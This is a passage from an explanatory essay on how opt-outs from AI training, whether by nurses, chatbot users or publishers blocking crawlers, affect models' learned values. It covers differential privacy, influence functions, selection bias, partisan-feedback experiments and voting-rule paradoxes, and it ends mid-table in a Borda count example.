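Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects, is the simplest way to get a guarantee like this. Suppose the nurse chooses between two answers. Her phone sends her real choice with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite choice otherwise. The company receives only the randomised answer, so she doesn't have to trust it to add the noise.

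At ε = 1, the phone sends the truth with probability 0.731. The developer can still estimate what people prefer overall, because

observed share = 0.731 × true share + 0.269 × (1 − true share).

If 55% of the reports favour blunt answers, the true share is about (0.55 − 0.269)/(0.731 − 0.269), or 61%. The noise makes this estimate less precise. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) show in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that it shrinks the effective number of ratings from n to n × ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))². At ε = 1, a thousand noisy ratings are about as informative as 214 ratings without noise.

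At this setting, the developer learns less about the nurse from her one noisy report than from her colleagues' preferences. A report favouring blunt answers multiplies the odds that she really prefers them by 2.72. Knowing that 80% of other nurses prefer blunt answers multiplies the odds by 4, taking them from even to 4 to 1.

Randomised response works badly for people who rate often. To keep a total limit of ε over m ratings, the phone must use ε/m for each one. With ten ratings and a total of 1, it would report the true rating only 52.5% of the time. By Wu and colleagues' formula, 10,000 ratings from a thousand people would then be worth about 25 unaltered ones, far fewer than if each person had given only one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method's error can grow as each person contributes more.

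Their alternative combines each person's ratings into one average contribution to a training step, removes outliers and adds noise to what is left. In tests on summarising text and controlling its sentiment, it did better than earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee, and the theoretical error falls as people give more ratings. But the company has to see the true ratings, and removing outliers could discard the contribution of someone whose preferences are very different from everyone else's.

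### Private preference training so far

Developers can now apply this kind of protection to fairly large models. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) protect only which of two answers a person preferred and treat the prompt and the answers as public. Reversing a preference changes the resulting training step along a single direction, so they add noise only in that direction. They trained models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters and report no notable loss of quality or efficiency.

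That would suit a paid rater comparing machine-written summaries, but it would do less for a nurse who presses thumbs-down after a conversation about a family illness, because the conversation itself is the sensitive part. The guarantee also applies to one comparison at a time, and it weakens with each further pass over the data.

Qi and colleagues tested private training on the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 120 societies about subjects such as politics, religion and gender. They took 94 questions, had a language model reword each one 20 times, and used the median answer from a group of respondents as the label. They fine-tuned models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to predict these labels. One privacy method, randomised response, changed some of the labels before training. A more general one, DP-SGD, instead added noise to the training steps.

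For the larger model, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.092 without any privacy protection. The best result was 0.089 with randomised response and 0.145 with DP-SGD. This doesn't show that randomised response protects privacy without reducing accuracy, because its best result came at ε = 16, where e^ε is almost 9 million. Qi and colleagues calculate that at ε = 9 the method would already change fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels on average, so the model with the best score had learned from practically unaltered data.

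Their second experiment is more informative. They trained a model to match the spread of opinion in different countries, and measured the similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Ordinary training raised the score from 0.686 to 0.843. With randomised response, the score reached 0.836 at ε = 5. At ε = 1, which gives real protection, it reached only 0.748, about 40% of the improvement from ordinary training.

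In the World Values Survey experiment, randomised response also protects the group's combined answer, which any one respondent may have barely affected. A respondent whose answers affect n labels gets the much looser limit of nε. Qi and colleagues leave proper protection for whole respondents to future work.

### Estimating the effect of one rating

Most developers who want to know how much a particular rating mattered can't afford to retrain a model without it. They can estimate the answer with an influence function, which gives the rate at which some result f changes as the weight on one training example changes:

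influence on f = −(gradient of f) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on that example).

The last term is the example's pull on the model's parameters. H measures how strongly the data as a whole constrains those parameters, and the first gradient measures how much f depends on them. To estimate the effect of removing the example, the developer multiplies the influence by −1/n, where n is the number of examples.

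The earlier painkiller question is small enough to check this by hand. Of 100 raters, 70 preferred a referral to a pharmacist, and the nurse was among the other 30. Her rating's pull is 0.7, and H is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Removing her rating should therefore raise the referral's lead by 0.7/(0.21 × 100), or 0.033. Refitting the reward model without her rating gives an increase of 0.034.

A real reward model has too many parameters for an exact calculation. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) approximate H and compress the gradient for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. To test their method, they reversed 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer answers. The method found the altered labels more reliably than GPT-4o or several standard outlier-detection methods. They also ran it on the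 original data, and human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled.

The scores depend on what the researchers measure. Min and colleagues calculated each comparison's effect on a separate validation set. To look for a bias towards length, they filled this set with comparisons in which the better answer was short. A developer could use the same method to estimate how much the nurse's ratings affected answers about painkillers. But if the validation set contained only the views of people who disagreed with her, her honest ratings would tend to look harmful.

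The derivation of these estimates assumes a loss with a simple bowl shape, which large neural networks don't have. In this study, the estimates also cover only the reward model, and the chatbot's behaviour depends on further training.

### Where in training a contribution counts

The earlier results from Bhatia and colleagues suggest that a person's example answers are usually more likely to affect a model's values than her ratings are, because fine-tuning set the models' stances and ordinary preference data seldom moved them far. The effect of ratings also depended on the training algorithm, which the raters did not choose. The researchers trained a model on the same preference data with three common methods. On immigration, PPO (which uses a separate reward model) raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 0.11, and SimPO raised it by 0.18. DPO raised it by only 0.02 and raised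 the probability of an opposing answer by 0.10.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. On questions that the training covered, the models' answers were more skewed towards the more common side than the training data was. On other questions, the models' answers followed the mixture when each group's share was between 30% and 70%, but changed little outside that range.

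If those patterns hold at a finer scale, the nurse's contribution would matter most on questions where opinion in the training data is fairly evenly divided. Where 90% of the material leans one way, her absence would change even less than her share of the data suggests. But the experiment moved a tenth of the data at a time, so it can't show the effect of one person.

Later training may also erase the effect of the nurse's absence from an early stage, depending partly on what the developer does. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of fine-tuning on a balanced mixture could remove a model's existing lean, while DPO on a balanced mixture left most of it in place.

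A model's preferences can also persist in other models trained on its output. When Liu and colleagues used their models to produce training material for smaller ones, the smaller models picked up the same preferences, even though the material contained no explicit questions of opinion. This is stronger evidence of values passing between models than WildChat's neutral replies, but it concerns the majority answers of large groups. Neither study varied the pretraining text, so neither shows how much the nurse's blog mattered.

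### Simulating people who never took part

A developer who lacks the nurse's preferences can also try to simulate them. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) describes an early version of this, the "People Machine" used by John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign. It divided American voters into 480 types and used old polls to predict how each would react to a change in his positions. A language model can do something similar for a group, or for one person if it has information about her. Simile, a company that builds such simulations, raised $100 million in February 2026.

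In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested such simulations on a long-running Dutch survey. They gave language models pre-2023 information about 500 respondents and asked the models to predict the same people's later answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) ran a similar test with German data in *Synthetic Personalities*, which also summarises two American studies. In one, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each; in the other, Peng and colleagues used answers to more than 500 survey questions per person. The scores in the table use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

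| Study | What the score measures | No personal information | Background only | Detailed personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Exact matches | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% |
| Peng and colleagues | Closeness to the real answer | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Park and colleagues | Accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers | – | 74% | 83% |

In the first two studies, most of the accuracy came from the model's general knowledge of how people answer surveys. Background facts such as age and household added a little, and the person's own past answers added little more. If the nurse had withheld her survey history from Peng and colleagues, their predictions of her answers would probably have been about as good. Park and colleagues, by contrast, found that long interviews improved predictions considerably. What the nurse says at length in chats may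 therefore be more useful to a developer than hundreds of her multiple-choice answers, and may matter more to withhold.

High accuracy scores can be misleading. Kinzinger and Hartmann report a best accuracy of 78.8% on 183 questions, but their measure gives partial credit. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the simulation scores 83%. Random answers scored 62.9% on a similar measure that Peng and colleagues used.

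The simulations were better at reproducing groups than individuals. In Jia and colleagues' test, detailed personal data cut the distance between simulated and real distributions of answers from 0.530 to 0.306, but raised exact matches by only about five percentage points. A developer might therefore still get a rough idea of what Dutch adults think about a familiar question if any one of them withheld their data.

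But in Peng and colleagues' study, the simulated people's answers varied less than those of the real participants on 154 of 164 measures. Jia and colleagues found that accuracy differed little across age groups or between men and women, but was lowest for people with rare patterns of answers. A simulation could replace the nurse's answer with little loss if she thinks much as other nurses do, but if she holds an unusual view, it would be more likely to give the common one in her name.

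## Finding out whose values remain after people opt out

One nurse who opts out is unlikely to change a shared chatbot much, but a large group can change it more, especially if its members think differently from the people who stay. Researchers call the resulting distortion selection bias.

In the earlier poll, 700 of 1,000 volunteers preferred blunt answers to gentle ones. Suppose 100 of the volunteers withdraw. If they are a typical mix, 630 of the remaining 900 prefer blunt answers, which is still 70%. But if 80 of the 100 preferred gentle answers, the share preferring blunt ones rises to 680 out of 900, or 75.6%. In general,

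shift = share who left × (figure for stayers − figure for leavers).

In the second case, that is 0.1 × (75.6 − 20), or about 5.6 percentage points. This figure doesn't change if many typical people leave, and it changes very little if only a few unusual people do.

Working out whether opt-outs have changed a model's values takes three comparisons:

- leavers with stayers, to see whether they differ;
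- the training data with and without the leavers, to see whether its make-up changes;
- models trained on each version of the data, to see whether they express different values.

A difference at one stage doesn't guarantee a difference at the next.

### Which publishers leave

Publishers are the easiest group to study, because anyone can read their robots.txt files. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% completely blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. The rate was 25.2% among the top thousand sites, and it was above 14% for news and politics sites but only 4.0% for shops.

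In *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, Zhu (2026) counted how many of 9,611 news and media publishers restricted at least one AI crawler. Zhu then compared 3,668 news outlets using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of political leaning and factual accuracy.

| Study and measure | Type of outlet | Share that blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, GPTBot | Politically neutral | 58.0% |
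| | Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| | Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| | High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| | Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| | Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |
| Zhu, any AI crawler | High factual accuracy | 47% |
| | Low factual accuracy | 8% |

The outlets that opted out differ greatly from those that stayed. Suppose neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets had each supplied 1,000 articles, and that outlets that blocked GPTBot published as many articles on average as those that didn't. Removing the blockers' articles would leave 420 neutral, 804 left-leaning and 959 right-leaning ones. The neutral share would fall from 33% to 19%, and the right-leaning share would rise to 44%.

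But the apparent advantage for the right depends on the measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined about 15,200 websites scored by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. Of the sites with a fairly balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. By this measure, the centre withdraws most and neither side gains much over the other.

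The gap also seems recent. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 2.6% of the balanced sites and 3.0% of the partisan ones blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. By 2025, the balanced sites were blocking it much more often than the partisan ones. This makes it unlikely that balanced sites had always been stricter about crawlers.

Publishers' choices about which crawlers to block depend partly on the tools they have. Zhu compared how each publisher treated the same AI company's training and search crawlers. High-accuracy publishers were 18 percentage points more likely to restrict training than search, compared with 4 points for low-accuracy publishers. The overall gap opened in August 2023, when OpenAI gave its training crawler a name that publishers could block. It narrowed after July 2024, when Cloudflare introduced a one-click tool that blocked AI crawlers as a group, including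 those used for search. Some blocks are platform defaults that publishers didn't choose.

Who opts out also varies by developer. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but explicitly refuse others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. A developer with enough money can therefore license some of the writing that its competitors lose.

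Counts based on robots.txt also miss refusals written in ordinary language, such as those in terms of service. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an estimate that robots.txt restricted only 5% of C4, another dataset drawn from Common Crawl, while robots.txt and terms of service together restricted 45%. If publishers who rely on their terms differ from those who edit robots.txt, the figures above misrepresent who has refused.

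### Whether the web data has changed

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English dataset drawn from Common Crawl. The share of text from high-accuracy outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. When they used the outlet ratings instead, hyperpartisan content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left. Both measures of partisanship rose, but their levels differ so much that the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

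Bouchaud and Ramaciotti rightly avoid attributing these changes to opt-outs. Their comparison starts about three years before OpenAI let publishers refuse GPTBot, so it includes everything else that happened to the web in that time. FineWeb also depends on CCBot, so a publisher who blocks only GPTBot stays in the dataset. And because Common Crawl collects only a fraction of the web each time, a different fraction could change the mix even if nobody had opted out.

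A cleaner test takes one set of pages and removes only the sites that opted out, as Fan and colleagues did to measure what developers lose by complying. They showed that opt-outs change the make-up of web data, leaving a smaller share of news and a larger share of personal blogs. They didn't sort the pages by politics or accuracy, but researchers could apply the same outlet ratings to their filtered and unfiltered data.

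Opt-outs may cover a growing share of web text. Fan and colleagues' filter, which used the rules of January 2025, removed 8% of the text in FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from the same dataset, all collected by Common Crawl before 2024. By August 2025, sites had barred Common Crawl from pages containing more than 20% of the sampled text. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second sample covered only the million most visited sites, where blocking is probably more common.

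The share of FineWeb that an automatic scorer rated highly educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen no sign of a political shift.

The shift could still affect what a model learns about people. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, in their sample, "immigrant" appeared unusually often with "detention" on sites with strongly Democratic audiences and with "illegal" on sites with strongly Republican ones. They didn't train any models, so we don't know whether a few more percentage points of such text would change a chatbot's answers.

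### Which people switch off training

For chatbots, the equivalent records belong to the companies. OpenAI has published data on how people use ChatGPT, drawn from 1.8 million conversations, but it excludes everyone who opted out of training. Outsiders can use it to study the people who remain, but they can't compare them with those who opted out.

In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the United Kingdom who used a chatbot at least once a month. They didn't mention privacy when recruiting, to avoid attracting people with a special interest in it. Only 15 of the 211 (7.1%) had opted out of training, though 61 knew they could. About three quarters were only slightly concerned about training or not concerned at all.

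Awareness was even lower in a larger survey. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, questioned 906 people in the United Kingdom who used chatbots every week in mid-2024. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out, and 53.8% didn't know that companies could use their data to improve a model. When the search company DuckDuckGo surveyed 1,944 American adults in June 2026, a majority still didn't know that most chatbots train on conversations by default, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026). DuckDuckGo markets its products on privacy, so it has an interest in that result.

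People who opt out therefore come from the minority who know they can. This doesn't show whether that minority has different values. Malki and colleagues think that age, gender and education probably influence people's attitudes to privacy and what they do about it, but a sample of 15 people is too small to show reliably who opts out.

Even without that information, the formula limits the possible shift. If 7.1% of users leave, the share of users who prefer blunt answers can't change by more than 7.1 percentage points, and it would change that much only if every leaver disagreed with every stayer. If the two groups differed by 20 points, the shift would be 1.4 points. This limit applies to users rather than messages, though. If leavers wrote three times as much as stayers, their departure would remove about 19% of the messages.

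Some people withhold part of their data without opting out. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, a small study published in 2026, describes how students used a chatbot with a panel of privacy tools.

In that study, four students opted out of training and five stayed in, which was the default. One of the five didn't mind sharing because the messages no longer contained the important details. Another planned to opt out but decided to stay in after reading the description of the setting. A developer would count both as staying in, but the first student had left it much less to learn from.

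In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 14% of participants who saw a training opt-out had used one for emotional conversations. Offering an opt-out may also discourage people from using a chatbot. Participants were less willing to use a chatbot with an opt-out than a chatbot with controls for deleting their data, partly because they found the opt-out hard to understand. Some conversations might therefore never take place, and they would be missing from the data even though nobody had refused to share them.

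A larger group is missing because they rarely or never use chatbots. Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults to find their participants. Only 35.7% of those screened used a chatbot every week, and men were more likely to do so than women. More people use chatbots now, but in a survey like this one, not using them keeps far more people out of the data than the training switch does.

A developer can't rule out selection bias even if the people who don't opt out match the census. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared volunteers from Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants, with a nationally representative sample. The volunteers closely matched the census on age and sex, but their attitudes to AI differed substantially from those of the national sample. This limits how much bias reweighting by age and sex can correct.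 It is also a reason for caution about both British surveys, which recruited through Prolific.

### How asking for consent changes the data

Consent can also affect data by changing how people behave once they know they are training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so somebody who turns down $2 out of $10 is giving up $2 to punish an unfair offer.

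*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants that their choices in a game would train an AI to play it. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an account from the researchers' university, WashU, these participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them a few dollars. They kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained the AI.

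In *Opting In?* (2026), the same researchers let participants decide whether to consent to training and whether to read how the AI would use their data. Most consented, and most didn't read about the data use. Those who consented without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, detailed information had about the same effect as a brief notice.

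Opt-outs can change how the resulting AI behaves. Suppose 80 out of 100 people don't read the information and reject 30% of unfair offers, while the 20 who read it reject 50%. An AI that imitates all of them will reject 34%. If the 20 readers withdraw, it will reject 30%, and the people who thought hardest about what they were teaching it will have no influence.

Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may have cared more about fairness from the start. The 2024 experiments are better evidence that knowing about the training changes behaviour, because the researchers decided whom to tell. *Opting In?* compares readers with non-readers, so it also provides little evidence about how people who refuse differ from those who agree.

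The same thing could happen with chatbot ratings. A nurse who knows her thumbs-up trains a model might reward the answer she thinks patients should get, even if she would have preferred a shorter one herself.

### How the design of a choice selects people

How a company presents a choice affects who shares data as well as how many people do. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for sharing their posts, likes, lists of friends and other data. The researchers randomly varied the default and showed people a list of prices from either $0 to $50 or $50 to $100.

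People wanted about 22% less money for their data when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in. When they had to choose without a default, the amount was in between. Seeing the lower prices reduced the amount they wanted by 37%. With a 22% reduction, someone who wanted $45 under an opt-in design would want about $35 if sharing were the default. A company offering $40 would therefore get her data only if sharing were the default.

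The people who put the lowest value on their data tended to be younger, poorer and less educated, and the design of the choice also influenced them most. By choosing the design that collects the most data, a company can therefore get even more data from people who were already over-represented. Lin and Strulov-Shlain estimate that a company should give up that design if it values a 10% reduction in bias more than a 0.36% increase in data volume.

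This complicates the argument that training on chats by default gives developers a more representative picture of their users. The conflict between volume and bias was strongest when the company collected data from a small share of people, and it tended to disappear as that share approached 100%. If about 93% of users stay in, as in Malki and colleagues' survey, the chats may represent users fairly well. If only a fifth of users joined a scheme, how well their chats represented everyone would depend much more on the scheme's design. But the comparison is loose, because chatbot companies don't usually pay people to leave training on.

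### Models trained on different groups' feedback

The last of the three comparisons needs models that differ only in whose data trained them. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) made pairs of identical copies of three open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They trained one copy in each pair on feedback that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other on the reverse.

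The researchers simulated the feedback rather than asking people to rate answers. The model wrote eight answers to each survey question, each of which had to pick one of the listed options. A simulated Democrat or Republican then preferred the option with the most support from that party in Pew Research Center surveys and rejected the one with the least. The researchers used these pairs of answers for preference training with DPO.

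The copies answered 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. Averaged over five runs, the two copies gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback chose answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. If the direction were random, all five runs would go that way only about 3% of the time.

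The effect could also spread to subjects the feedback didn't cover. When the researchers left a whole policy area out of training, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on about 40% of the questions in that area under the original prompt. The spread was weaker and less consistent in the other two models.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because Törnberg and colleagues didn't train a matching pair on the same mix of feedback. A smaller test, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters, gives a rough idea of how much. They replaced increasing shares of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback drawn from the whole population. Disagreement fell from 31.9% with none replaced to 16.9% with half replaced and 3.8% with all replaced. Both copies were then learning from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% is probably mostly chance. The team ran each version only once, so the exact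 figures could easily change.

Several choices made the effect easier to detect. Under gentler training, the copies of Qwen disagreed on only 3.1% of questions, and the copies of Mistral on only 3.8%. The simulated users were also more uniform than real ones. If 55% of real Democrats support one option and 45% another, every simulated Democrat prefers the first.

The 90/10 mix is also extreme. If the two parties started with equal numbers, about 89% of the Republicans and none of the Democrats would have to leave to produce it. If 7.1% of the Republicans left, the mix would be about 52/48. The experiment is good evidence that a model's politics can depend on whose feedback trains it, but it is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary opt-outs.

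In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. They then trained separate versions of seven models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants, using the same number of ratings from both groups in each pair.

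The differences were small but consistent. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points. Women's ratings made the answers 3.5 points less toxic than men's did. Because these figures compare one group with another, the change would probably be about half as large if all the conservatives left an evenly mixed group.

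Unlike the simulated partisans, people in the same group often disagreed with one another, which probably helps explain the smaller effects. The effects also didn't extend to qualities other than the one rated. Training on women's ratings of toxicity, for example, made no significant difference to emotional awareness. Another language model scored the responses, though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

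How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for taking the majority view and 0.039 for using only answers on which all the raters agreed. That last reduction may be small partly because there was less data, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Even so, a developer who discards disputed ratings can exclude the views of far more people than an opt-out switch does.

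### Leaving one chatbot for another

People can also withdraw their feedback by switching to a different chatbot. If they let the new chatbot's company train on their conversations, their preferences move from one company's data to another's. For example, if nurses who dislike flattery all switched to a competitor, the original company would lose some of the feedback that discourages flattery, and the competitor would gain it.

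Politics already seems to influence which AI systems people choose. Törnberg and colleagues draw on an earlier experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. When participants chose again, 71% went back to a model they had preferred.

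The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the paid one. With two equally popular models and two equally large parties, a gap of 19.9 points would split each model's audience about 60/40 between the parties. That is a real difference, but much smaller than the 90/10 mix in the training experiment.

Törnberg and colleagues then simulated how 5,000 users and four models might influence each other over time. Users chose the model closest to their politics, each model moved towards its own users' feedback, and the users chose again. Small differences between the models could grow as each one attracted a more distinct audience. They didn't grow under other plausible settings, particularly when a strong pull towards a shared baseline kept the models similar. When the researchers shuffled the feedback between models, most of the divergence disappeared.

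The simulation assumes that users notice the differences feedback creates and switch because of them. Nobody has tested this assumption directly. Pooling feedback would also be much easier within one company than between competitors.

### From real opt-outs to a deployed model

No published study appears to trace how real people's opt-outs affect the values of a deployed chatbot. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that measuring their effect in practice would take direct evidence from companies' feedback systems, model updates and users' behaviour.

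Most of what researchers need to study the effect of publishers' opt-outs already exists, but in separate pieces. A simple first step would be to put political survey questions to the models that Fan and colleagues trained with and without opted-out sites. Research on individual users lacks more basic information, because nobody outside the companies knows how users who opt out differ from those who don't.

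Researchers can't measure the effect of opt-outs by looking only at a finished model's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that models tuned with RLHF moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and reflected those of older and religious adults less well. Older people might be missing because they opted out, never used a chatbot or were never hired as raters, and the model's answers could look the same in each case. Opt-outs probably don't explain the 2023 finding, since most of the ratings in published research came from paid raters.

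A study of real opt-outs also needs data from the very people who have refused to provide it. A developer could invite them to answer a short, voluntary survey about their values. It could then collect ratings from people who had agreed to the research, and train one model on all the ratings and another without those from people whose survey answers resembled the leavers'. The survey would miss leavers who wanted nothing more to do with the company. The developer would also have to train each model several times, because ordinary opt-outs might change a model's answers less than random variation between training runs does.

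## Combining preferences when some people are missing

A developer may never learn what absent people think, but it still has to choose how to treat them when it combines everyone else's preferences, and ignoring them is one of the choices.

Suppose a developer asks 100 nurses whether its chatbot should become blunter by default. Of the 60 who reply, 36 are in favour and 24 are against. The result depends on what the developer does about the 40 who don't reply.

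| Treatment of the missing 40 | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 36 of 60 in favour, or 60% | They would have split like the others, or have given up their say |
| Count them as neutral, with half a vote each way | 56 of 100, or 56% | They don't mind either way |
| Estimate their views (here, 12 in favour) | 48 of 100, or 48% | The estimate is accurate, and they accept a guess made on their behalf |
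| Let absence block the change, by requiring a majority of all 100 | 36 of 100, so no change | Keeping the present default is the safer choice |

Ordinary preference training leaves people out, but the developer applies the result to everyone, so the result also amounts to a rough estimate of the missing people's views.

Counting missing people as neutral moves the result towards an even split. It can't reverse a majority between two options, but it can defeat a proposal that needs more than a bare majority. If the developer required 58% support, the change would pass if the 40 were left out, but fail if each of them counted as half a vote for and half a vote against.

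An estimate can do better than either if the developer knows something about the absent nurses. But if a nurse refused because she didn't want anyone to infer her opinions, an estimate would infer them anyway. Delegation would give her more control. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could elect representatives to give feedback, or pass their own say to someone they trust, who could pass it on again.

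Blocking a change because some people are missing counts their silence as a vote against it. The chatbot always has some default, so a block keeps the old one, which the absent nurses may like even less. Blocking also lets people who have never heard of the question hold up a change, so using this rule requires first deciding whose values should count.

The reason someone is missing also matters. *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates* (Laraki and Varloot, 2023) studies juries in which nobody grades every candidate. It distinguishes voters who had no right to grade a candidate, voters who cast a blank vote and voters who didn't respond. Under its proposed rules, the organisers fill in a grade for ineligible voters and blank votes, using what they know about the voter and the candidate. They either give non-responses a different estimate or leave them out.

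Leaving people out is safest when chance decides who is missing. In LaPrimaire.org, a citizens' primary before the 2017 French presidential election, the organisers asked each voter to grade five of the 12 candidates, drawn at random. An average of about 4,450 people graded each candidate, and who graded whom depended largely on the draw rather than on the voters' opinions.

A missing thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because the company can't tell from an empty field whether the user refused, had no opinion, or didn't notice the button.

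### When staying away gets a better result

People who stay away would normally expect to lose influence. Under some voting rules they can get a better result by doing so.

A voting rule satisfies the participation property if nobody ever gets a worse result by voting sincerely than by staying away. If f(R) is the winner when a group R votes and f(R − i) is the winner when member i stays home, then i must like f(R) at least as much as f(R − i), for every possible group and every set of rankings. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, credit Fishburn and Brams with introducing the property. Fishburn and Brams showed that the single transferable vote, a common voting rule, violates it, and called this the no-show paradox.

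With a single winner, that rule becomes instant runoff. Voters rank the options, and the option with the fewest first-place votes drops out. Each of its ballots then goes to that voter's next choice, and this repeats until one option has a majority.

Suppose a developer uses instant runoff to choose the default answer to the earlier question about a painkiller's maximum dose. Answer A gives only the figure, B adds a warning, and C refers the user to a pharmacist.

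- 35 voters rank A, B, C.
- 30 voters rank B, C, A.
- 40 voters put C first.

B has the fewest first-choice votes and drops out. Its 30 ballots pass to C, which beats A by 70 to 35. The 35 people who wanted the plain figure get their last choice.

If ten of those 35 stay home, A has only 25 first-place votes and drops out instead. Its ballots pass to B, which beats C by 55 to 40. The ten get their second choice because they didn't vote.

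The example violates the participation property even though that property concerns single voters. If the ten voters leave one at a time, one departure changes the winner from C to B, and the voter who makes that departure does better by leaving.

Instant runoff chose C even though 65 of the 105 voters prefer B to C. Rules based on such head-to-head contests can still produce the paradox. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, and a Condorcet-consistent rule picks it whenever there is one. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation once there are at least four options and 25 voters.

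Brandt and colleagues found the exact limit by turning the question into a very large logical formula and giving it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make such a formula true. For four options and up to 11 voters, the solver constructed a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation. They proved that no such rule exists for 12 or more voters.

Maximin, a well-known voting rule, picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. Brandt and colleagues show that voting under this rule can leave a voter worse off than abstaining, which is called the no-show paradox. They start with six ballots on options a, b, c and d. If the rule picks a or b, they add a voter who ranks the options a, b, c, d. That makes c the only winner, and the new voter likes c less than a or b. If the rule picks c or d, they add a voter with the reverse ranking. Then b wins, and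 that voter likes b less than c or d. The paradox therefore arises with seven voters, however the rule breaks ties.

These theorems prove that a bad case exists, but not how common it is. A committee of 11 choosing among four defaults could avoid the problem altogether, but a developer with thousands of raters couldn't rule it out under any Condorcet-consistent rule.

### Rules under which voting never hurts

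A scoring rule gives each option points according to its place on each ballot, and the option with the most points wins. The best-known example is Borda count. When there are three options, it gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third.

To apply it to the painkiller vote, suppose 20 of the 40 people who put C first rank A second, and the other 20 rank B second.

| Answer | Points if all 105 vote | Points if ten of the A, B, C voters stay home |
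|---|---|---|
| A, the plain figure | 90 | 70 |
| B, the figure with a warning | 115 | 105 |
| C, the referral | 110 | 110 |

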